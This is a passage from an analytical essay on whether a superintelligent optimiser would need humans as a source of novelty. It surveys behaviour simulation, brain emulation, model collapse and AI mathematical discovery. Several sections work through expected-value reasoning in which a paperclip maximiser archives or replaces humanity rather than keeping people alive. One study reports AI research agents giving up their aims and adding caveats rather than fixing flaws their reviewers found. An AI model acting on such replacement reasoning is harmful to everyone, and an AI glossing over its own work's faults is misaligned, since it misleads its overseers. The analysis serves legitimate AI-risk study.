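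Newer results suggest that part of the weakness comes from how developers train general-purpose models. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Averaged over 29 domains, it correctly predicted 50% of withheld answers, compared with 39–42% for three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In four domains that its prediction training had not covered, Chiron's score fell to 39%, compared with 37% for the next-best model.

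Chiron's advantage was much larger in simulating whole groups. Psychologists often express an experiment's effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the averages are 5.0 and 5.5 and the spread is 1, the effect is 0.5. A simulation that gets both averages right but produces a spread of only 0.25 will give an effect of 2. The general models made this kind of mistake in 15 experiments that Chiron had not seen. Their average errors were between 1.25 and 3.9, compared with 0.22 for Chiron. In one experiment, each general model produced a pair of conditions in which the simulated participants did not vary at all.

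Ye and colleagues built Chiron from a smaller model, which had an error of 0.80 before they adapted it, well below the errors of the more capable general models. They attribute this difference to the training of chatbots to give answers people approve of, which favours the most typical answers. If they are right, the lack of variety is a side effect of training rather than a fixed limit of machines, and training on human statistics can undo much of it. However, Ye and colleagues were testing their own model, and they still consider validation with real people essential.

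Machines therefore reproduce the statistical pattern of behaviour much better than they reproduce individuals. This weakens premise 4 if an optimiser needs only the pattern. But these studies mostly test predictions of which option a person will choose or what rating they will give. They don't show whether simulated people would come up with ideas as new as those of real people, and the novelty argument depends on that.

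### Brain emulation and its cost

Brain emulation is the harder task of copying a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Such a model could respond as the original person would to situations that appear in no record, and could report a childhood memory because it had the memory.

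Simulating a brain requires a map of its connections, a record of how its cells behave, and a computer that can run the result. All three are far out of reach for a human brain. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain that researchers had scanned in enough detail to see individual connections was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contained about 16,000 cells, and the original release included only 104 that people had checked for errors. Scanning one whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At between $0.5 million and $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $15–300 billion.

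The method also destroys the brain, because technicians have to preserve it with chemicals and cut it into extremely thin slices. An optimiser that replaced people this way would have to kill them or wait for them to die.

Even a perfect map would not be enough, because it would show which cells connect but not fully how they affect one another. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever be able to record every cell in a living human brain, but they hope that researchers can learn to infer function from structure by studying worms, fish and flies. In the fruit fly, models based on a complete map have predicted the function of circuits for feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress so far is weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence could go.

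The computing requirements are easier to estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse brain cell takes 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15–30 kilobytes of memory. If human cells need about the same, simulating the 86 billion in a human brain would take 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second and 1.3–2.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

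A human body at rest uses about 100 watts. The table compares this with three rough estimates of the power used by an emulation running at normal speed.

| Basis of the estimate | Power | Equivalent in human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation only, at 10^12 operations per joule | 26–340 kilowatts | 260–3,400 |
| Enough current chips to hold the model in memory | 4.5–9 megawatts | 45,000–90,000 |
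| A past simulation with 86 billion simplified cells | 270–500 megawatts | 2.7–5 million |

The first row assumes an efficiency close to the peak of current AI chips. The second assumes chips that each have 288 gigabytes of memory and draw about a kilowatt. It is probably the most realistic for hardware of this generation, because memory and the links between chips limit large simulations more than calculation does. The third row is based on a simulation by Lu and colleagues, which used 14,012 graphics chips and ran 65–119 times slower than a real brain. The row assumes 300 watts per chip and enough extra chips to match a real brain's speed. All three figures would rise enormously if a faithful emulation had to include individual molecules.

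With current technology, a human is tens of thousands of times more energy-efficient than an emulation of one, although the 100 watts counted for the human covers only the food a body burns, not the energy used by the farms and houses that support it. This advantage may not last. The brain uses only about 20 watts, so physics allows a machine to do the same work with very little power. If the efficiency of emulation doubled every two years, the gap in the second row would close in a little over 30 years.

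Scanning one brain and copying the software N times would also take fewer resources than scanning N brains, as Kent points out. Suppose a scan uses 1,000 units of resources and running an emulation for a lifetime uses 1. A hundred emulations of one person would then use 1,100 units, while emulations of a hundred different people would use 100,100.

For an optimiser that wants novelty, however, identical copies add nothing. If each copy of a person called Alice starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, every copy will live exactly the same life. The optimiser would have to give the copies different experiences. Small differences would be enough, because chaos would in time turn them into very different lives. The optimiser would then get many people from a single scan, but they would all share Alice's past and probably many of her habits, so they might surprise it less than the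 same number of people with nothing in common.

### Stored scans

An optimiser could also scan people and store the scans until it had a use for them. The raw images of one human brain would fill 2–2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), although Zanichelli and colleagues report that compression has shrunk images of this type by a factor of up to 128. The finished model of that brain would be about a million times smaller than the raw images, at 1.3–2.6 petabytes. Models of all eight billion people would take up 1–2.1 × 10^25 bytes. If the optimiser stored them at 200 petabytes per gram, about the density researchers have achieved in experiments with DNA, the archive would weigh 50–100 tonnes.

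An archive like this would weaken the argument that an optimiser should wait before it does something irreversible. In the earlier example, using the Earth at once was worth 20 to a paperclip maximiser and waiting a century was worth 27.1, because of a 5% chance that humans would turn out to be worth 200. Suppose the maximiser could instead archive everybody, use the Earth at once, and later learn from the archive whether humans were valuable and bring them back if they were. If q is the chance that the archive works, this plan is worth

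20 + 0.05 × q × 200 = 20 + 10q

It is better than waiting if q is above 0.71. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to wait, and keep people alive, only if it doubted its archive.

To reduce the doubt, the optimiser would have to make an emulation and compare it with the person. Since scanning destroys the brain, it would have to study the person thoroughly beforehand, or test the emulation against records and what friends know of the person. It would need a supply of living people until these tests ended. Afterwards the archive could hold everything that people knew and could do on the day of the scan, but nothing they might have invented later, unless the optimiser ran the emulations.

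### When a simulation may be a person

If an emulation of Alice has her memories, makes her decisions and begs not to be switched off, it may be a person. *AI Needs Us?* takes this problem from the novelist Iain M. Banks, who called it the Simming Problem. In his fiction, superintelligent machines can sometimes get useful answers about a society only by modelling its members in such detail that the models hope and suffer. Ending the simulation would then amount to genocide. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for such wrongs committed by an AI against minds inside a computer.

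Whether an emulation would be conscious is an open question. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, so a faithful emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious too. Kent notes that on other theories consciousness could depend on the physical material, so a computer that behaved exactly like Alice might feel nothing. Whether a conscious emulation would be the same person as Alice is also unclear. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that being the same person over time is a matter of psychological continuity, which an emulation could have. Kent thinks later discoveries could change our minds about this, as the discovery of DNA gave people a new way to define fatherhood.

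Kent asks whether running the same happy life N times is N times as good as running it once, or no better, because there is still only one life. The same question applies to suffering. If an optimiser repeated one painful day of Alice's life a million times to test its software, it would do either a million times as much harm as a single run or no more.

These questions affect what it would mean for humans to be preserved for their novelty, though they make no difference to a paperclip maximiser, which would give no weight to the suffering of Alice or her copies. If emulations are people, an optimiser that replaced humanity with them would in a sense have preserved humans, but it could run, alter and delete them as it liked. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* similarly argued that survival inside simulations would still leave people powerless, might involve suffering on a large scale, and would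 follow the death of most people alive now.

An AI that did care about suffering would have to count the harm to simulated people as part of S, the loss from using a substitute. That would strengthen the case for leaving real humans alone, but such an AI would already have a moral reason to do so.

An optimiser that chose models only for their results would probably use the coarsest one that gave the information it needed, since coarse models take less computing power. Many of its simulations might then resemble today's digital twins more than people. It would need a faithful emulation only when nothing simpler behaved as humans do, and those emulations would be the simulations most likely to be people.

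## Whether artificial systems can make discoveries without humans

An optimiser that wants discoveries may not need people or simulations of people, because it could build something else to make the discoveries. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* made a more general argument. Before life began, the universe contained only things that had happened to form, such as rocks and stars. A superintelligence could make things on purpose, including things designed to be interesting, which nothing that merely happened to form was designed to be. On this view, humanity is a relic like the rocks, except for purposes that refer to humanity or the past.

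Humans are one possible arrangement of matter, so the best possible source of discoveries is at least as good as humans. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* asked how likely it was that a flourishing human society would be the best source a superhuman mind could devise. That seems very unlikely, but the optimiser would have to find the better source and build it.

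Suppose humans supply discoveries worth 100 a century, and keeping them uses resources worth 1 a century. A purpose-built source would supply 300 a century, but developing it would use resources worth 1,000. An optimiser that replaced humans with this source would be far behind after one century, level after about five, and ahead by 2,000 to 990 after ten. A patient optimiser would therefore be willing to use a very large amount of resources on development, provided that a machine can make discoveries without people.

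### Whether simulation is sterile

According to the complexity post, simulation is "sterile" because it only works out the consequences of what a machine already knows.

This is correct for facts about the outside world. Let W be an unknown fact, D the data a machine holds, and R the result of any calculation on that data. Information theory then gives

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Calculation can't add information about W that the data did not contain. In the earlier example, a paperclip maximiser did not know whether mine B was rich or empty. If everything it has recorded fits both possibilities equally well, it could calculate for a million years and the chance would still be 50%. It has to survey the mine.

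The inequality doesn't account for the effort of calculation, so it can't be used to measure what a machine with limited time gains by drawing conclusions from information it already has. For example, the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. Anybody who knows the number has enough information to determine its factors, so working them out adds nothing by the measure above, but it still helps somebody who needs them.

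Chess shows how large this gain can be. A short program could play perfectly by trying every possible continuation, so in that sense the rules already determine perfect play. But chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^18 years to get through them all.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns to find strong moves without records of human games and without examining every position. It starts with the rules and a neural network with random settings. At each turn, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program then adjusts the network so its estimates come closer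 to the moves the search chose and to the actual result, and plays again.

In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its play had improved during training without any added outside data.

A defender of the post could reply that AlphaZero had the shortest description of chess, the rules, from the beginning. But that description takes 3 × 10^18 years to use, so it is of little practical help. Schmidhuber's theory, which also treats learning as compression, doesn't require new data for progress. In the earlier table, the observer saved about 950 bits by finding a rule in a sequence it had already stored.

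An optimiser would still need some facts from outside, but it could collect most of them itself with drills, telescopes and laboratories. It could also make new alloys or microbes and observe what they do. These would be physical experiments, and their results could differ from what the optimiser predicted. The post's author answered a similar suggestion by saying that interference contaminates the data, as when a language model learns from another model's text. That is a good reason not to disturb people whose undisturbed behaviour the optimiser wants to study, but it does not apply to pulling on a wire to see when it breaks. The facts that only humans can supply are mostly facts about humans, which the replacement reply already treats as an exception.

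### Open-ended systems that stop

A system that makes some discoveries alone might still run out of them. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, open-ended because it kept finding ways to win that experts had not foreseen but could learn from. They also call it narrow. Such self-play alone can't produce science that combines ideas from distant fields, and people can learn from its discoveries largely because people invented the game.

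Their second example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. AdA kept developing new abilities for about a month of training. Then the novelty began to level off, because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was too small. An optimiser could use richer tasks and a larger network, but AdA shows that a very large number of tasks doesn't guarantee lasting novelty.

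Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to go further. A model can vary existing ideas and judge which variations are interesting, because it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. The system therefore depends on what people have already written, but not necessarily on living people.

### How an evolutionary search works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems whose results a computer can score automatically. One of its problems was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

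1. A person writes a first program that arranges the circles and a second program that scores the arrangement. The scoring program rejects any arrangement in which circles overlap or stick out of the square, and otherwise adds up the radii.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from an archive and shows them to a language model with their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
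4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores its arrangement.
5. The archive keeps programs that score well, along with some that score less well but work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.
6. AlphaEvolve returns to step 2.

A search can make progress even if most of its proposals are useless. If one in 1,000 improves the score, a run of 10,000 proposals will produce about ten improvements, and later proposals can build on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum of the radii for 26 circles packed into a unit square from 2.634 to 2.635.

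The scoring program is short, but it is the search's only definition of success. If the person forgot to forbid overlaps, the search could stack 26 circles, each as wide as the square, on top of each other and get a worthless score of 13.

People have to supply the scoring program for AlphaEvolve because the system is meant to serve their goals. A paperclip maximiser already has an objective, so it could write its own scoring programs for whatever helps it make paperclips, such as the strength of a wire per gram of steel. If no program could calculate the strength accurately, it could make the wire and test it.

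### Open problems on a fixed budget

Mathematics has an unusually general way of scoring answers, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, even if nobody has proved the statement before. People still have to decide which statements are worth proving and check that the Lean version of a statement means what they intended.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a controlled test of AI that used Lean and questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models made one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6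 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four models solved none.

At that rate, each solution costs about $10,000 in computing. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for those five.

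| Number and subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548: trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: networks that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

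Conjecture 1, the oldest, concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number in such a set can be. He conjectured that for a set of n numbers, it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. For conjecture 74, Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of network existed, and Astra showed that it does not.

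Nobody had a proof or disproof of any of the 68 in August, so the answers were new to experts. It is harder to say whether the ideas were new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only routine changes to well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for three well-known problems, including one about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and considers AI's solutions to them a watershed.

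The test may also underestimate Astra, because the model had to write its argument in Lean. It might find a correct proof and then use up its budget recreating standard results that Lean's library lacks.

These scores went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

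### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's paid ChatGPT Pro service.

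About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

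It is also unclear who chose all the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that Bloom did for the Erdős test. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that solving problems is different from finding them, and cite the mathematician Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them.

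Earlier announcements give reasons for caution about novelty. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

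A result that relies on recent human ideas can still be a real discovery, since human mathematicians use each other's ideas too. But that reliance affects how much an optimiser would lose without people. If AI mostly completes arguments that people have recently begun, its rate of discovery might fall if people stopped beginning new ones. None of these results shows how well a model would do after a century without new human mathematics.

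A Lean check doesn't show how important a result is. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it secret. After they released it, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputed its significance in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He rejected claims that it solved half of the Yang–Mills prize problem and saw in it few of the new ideas the subject needs. He also wrote that the committee had mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in ordinary language.

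A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code contained a different solution from the one in the paper.

### A proof nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it with several independent programs and certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, general acceptance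 by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge chose the problem and steered the research towards a promising approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge substituted a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out, so the full argument was new even to him. He has not published a version that people can read, because the machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

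The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. She is right that Claude built on human work, but those structures are now in libraries, and an optimiser could go on using them even if nobody were left to add more. Alpöge's contribution is better evidence that living people still matter, since he supplied the approach that Claude completed.

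Caraiani also said that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true. An optimiser that needed only the truth of a theorem could use a proof of 17 million lines as easily as a short one. But understanding also has practical value, because a clear proof shows which idea might solve the next problem. Reducing the 250,000 pages to 50 would be enormous progress in compression. Alpöge intends to write the argument up properly himself, but there is no obvious reason why a later machine could not do the same.

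### Experiments and open-ended research

Research outside mathematics usually has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Suppose a company announces that its AI helped discover a new enzyme, and a laboratory replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the AI. If the laboratory is right, people chose the subject and already knew at least part of the discovery. Settling the dispute would require records of who knew what, as well as laboratory work to establish what the enzyme does.

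Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended questions in AI research. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that AI models adopt, and the other was about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. They could use the internet, $3,000 of credit for the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

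| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The authors rejected both papers, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. Each paper scored highest, or joint highest, on originality. The reviewers said that the work included new datasets and some new methods, but that it built mainly on earlier research and its conclusions did not follow from its evidence.

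The agents began with ideas much like the original authors'. They tested these ideas on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

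This is stronger evidence than most tests of AI research, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and the agents could not look up the answers. Still, Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers also knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own methods. Repeating one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result does not depend on a single model.

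AI systems have done better in blind peer review, where reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. One of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

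The contrast with mathematics suggests that AI systems currently do best when a program can check whether an answer is good, and worse when they have to judge whether an approach is working. In the earlier model of research, humans who can make that judgement would then be complements to AI, and better AI would make them more useful for a while. An optimiser would need a reasonable number of skilled researchers for this, but not eight billion people.

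An optimiser might not need humans for long. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and the Erdős problems show how much can change within two months. Even a lasting weakness in today's systems would be poor evidence about a superintelligence. It would need human judgement only if choosing and assessing research were among the few things people still did better.

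## Whether AI output loses variety without new human material

AI systems learned to write, prove theorems and suggest experiments from material people produced. If people stopped producing it, later systems would have to learn from old human material, measurements of the world, or the output of earlier systems. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* predicted in 2023 that learning from earlier systems would cause trouble, and that text from GPT-4 would already bias its successor, GPT-5. If training on AI output always reduces variety, an optimiser will always need some outside source, and premise 4 (replacing humans would take more resources than keeping them) becomes easier to defend.

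### How model collapse happens

Researchers call this loss model collapse. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 texts, each of a different kind. A model learns to produce every kind with equal probability, and then writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that a given kind is missing from the new texts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so roughly 370 kinds disappear. The next model learns only from the new texts, so it can't produce the missing kinds, and it produces the others in the proportions in which they appeared. When it writes 1,000 texts, more kinds disappear by chance. About 160 kinds remain after ten rounds and about 20 after 100, and eventually there is only one. Every model in this example learns its data perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from the limited size of the samples.

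Something similar happens with a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes people's heights fairly well. Suppose a model estimates the average and the spread (standard deviation) of M heights, draws M new heights from the fitted curve, estimates again from those, and so on. After n rounds,

typical spread ≈ original spread × e^(−n / 2(M − 1))

The spread shrinks because the random errors compound. If it falls by 10% in one round and rises by 10% in the next, it ends at 99% of its starting value.

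| Rounds | Typical spread with 100 heights per round | Typical spread with 1,000 heights per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 100 | 6.0 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 500 | 0.8 cm | 7.8 cm |
| 1,000 | 0.06 cm | 6.1 cm |

Rare cases disappear first. If the average height is 170 cm and the standard deviation is 10 cm, about one person in 740 is taller than 200 cm. If the standard deviation falls to 6 cm, only about one in three million is. Larger samples slow this loss of variety but do not stop it.

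The first prominent result came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They prove that if a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its spread eventually shrinks to zero for any fixed sample size. They also describe errors that arise when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or when training fails to find the best fit.

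In another test, each version of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, learned from text that the previous version had generated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later versions increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. An optimiser that measured novelty only by Shannon surprise would score those errors as novel.

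In a second version of the test, Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round, and performance declined only slightly. They concluded that developers need to preserve the original data and keep obtaining new data that language models did not generate.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if each model's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, they generated a new collection of the same size and trained a new model from scratch. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original type of story when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as before or slightly better when the new stories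 were added to the old ones.

They also prove that in a simple linear model, keeping all the data puts a fixed limit on the error. In round i, the new data make up 1/i of the total, so a random error in them moves the model's estimate by only 1/i as much. Researchers usually measure error as a square, so round i adds 1/i² to it:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

If each round replaces all the data, every round adds as much error as the model had after training once on real data. An intermediate method discards the old data but makes each new synthetic set larger, so that round i adds 1/i of that amount. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the same amount.

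| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit.

A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that all variety survives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. When they replaced the data, the models ended up drawing nearly the same face every time. Keeping the data slowed this loss of variety considerably, but the error still rose gradually. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, while details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. If an optimiser's goal is novelty, those details could matter more than the average.

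*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the more hopeful result. It finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. In a simple version of the problem, real heights average 170 cm and synthetic heights average 172 cm. If half of the data is synthetic, the model's estimate of the average will settle at 171 cm however many heights it is trained on.

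The two results mostly concern different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether the error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* tests whether a mixture is as good as the same amount of real data. A mixture can be worse than real data even if its error stays bounded. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the *share* of real data falls towards zero even when data accumulate. After 100 rounds of equal size, only 1% of the pool is real, but all the original data remain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that larger samples can't prevent collapse if synthetic data replace everything, and that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

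An optimiser should also find the problem easier than these experiments suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mixed real and generated data indiscriminately to imitate an internet full of unlabelled AI text, whereas an optimiser could label everything it generated and give more weight to real data.

### Fresh data, checking and living people

"Real" data in this research need not come from people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written all of the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their original data. In another of their experiments, the original data were 40,000 molecular shapes. The models avoided collapse because their training data still included examples of what they were supposed to imitate.

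New real data can help in the same way. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises several theoretical results on when such data stabilise repeated training. It also proposes a way to forecast, from one round of training, how likely later models are to lose a chosen set of rare cases. An optimiser with a reliable forecast could collect new data only where it expected a loss, which would take fewer resources than observing everything.

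Checking output before reusing it is another remedy. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the accepted answers are right, so the next model trains on more accurate data than the first model's unfiltered output. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determined who had won.

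But a checker can only choose among the answers it receives. If a useful method appears in one of every 10,000 outputs, a batch of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. A checker that keeps only the highest-scoring answers may even speed up the loss of variety. AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of varied programs to try to prevent this.

Whether an optimiser needs living humans to prevent collapse therefore depends on what it wants its models to describe.

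| What the models should describe | What could keep them accurate | Are living humans necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human writing | A stored copy | No |
| Metals, microbes or weather | New measurements | No |
| Mathematics | A proof checker | No |
| What people will write or do next | New observations of people | Yes |

Research on model collapse supports premise 4 only in the case in the last row, and only if the optimiser has some reason to care what people do next. However, none of the remedies in the other rows guarantees new ideas. A stored library preserves the variety people have already produced, but an optimiser might want variety that nobody has produced yet. Studies of originality bear more directly on that possibility.

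### Stories written with AI help

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

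Access to one idea raised the novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who had scored lowest for creativity on a word-association test beforehand gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how alike the stories were. Software converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With these scores multiplied by 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the others in its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. These increases are small, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points.

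Each writer did better with AI, but their stories became more alike. An optimiser choosing one story would prefer the group with AI help, but one collecting thousands might prefer the unaided group, because each new story would repeat less of what it already had. The experiment also suggests that human variety could decline if people rely on the same few AI systems.

### Research ideas before and after testing

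For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 expert researchers to write one idea each about language models, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. Software rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human writers may not have been at their best, since most of them thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

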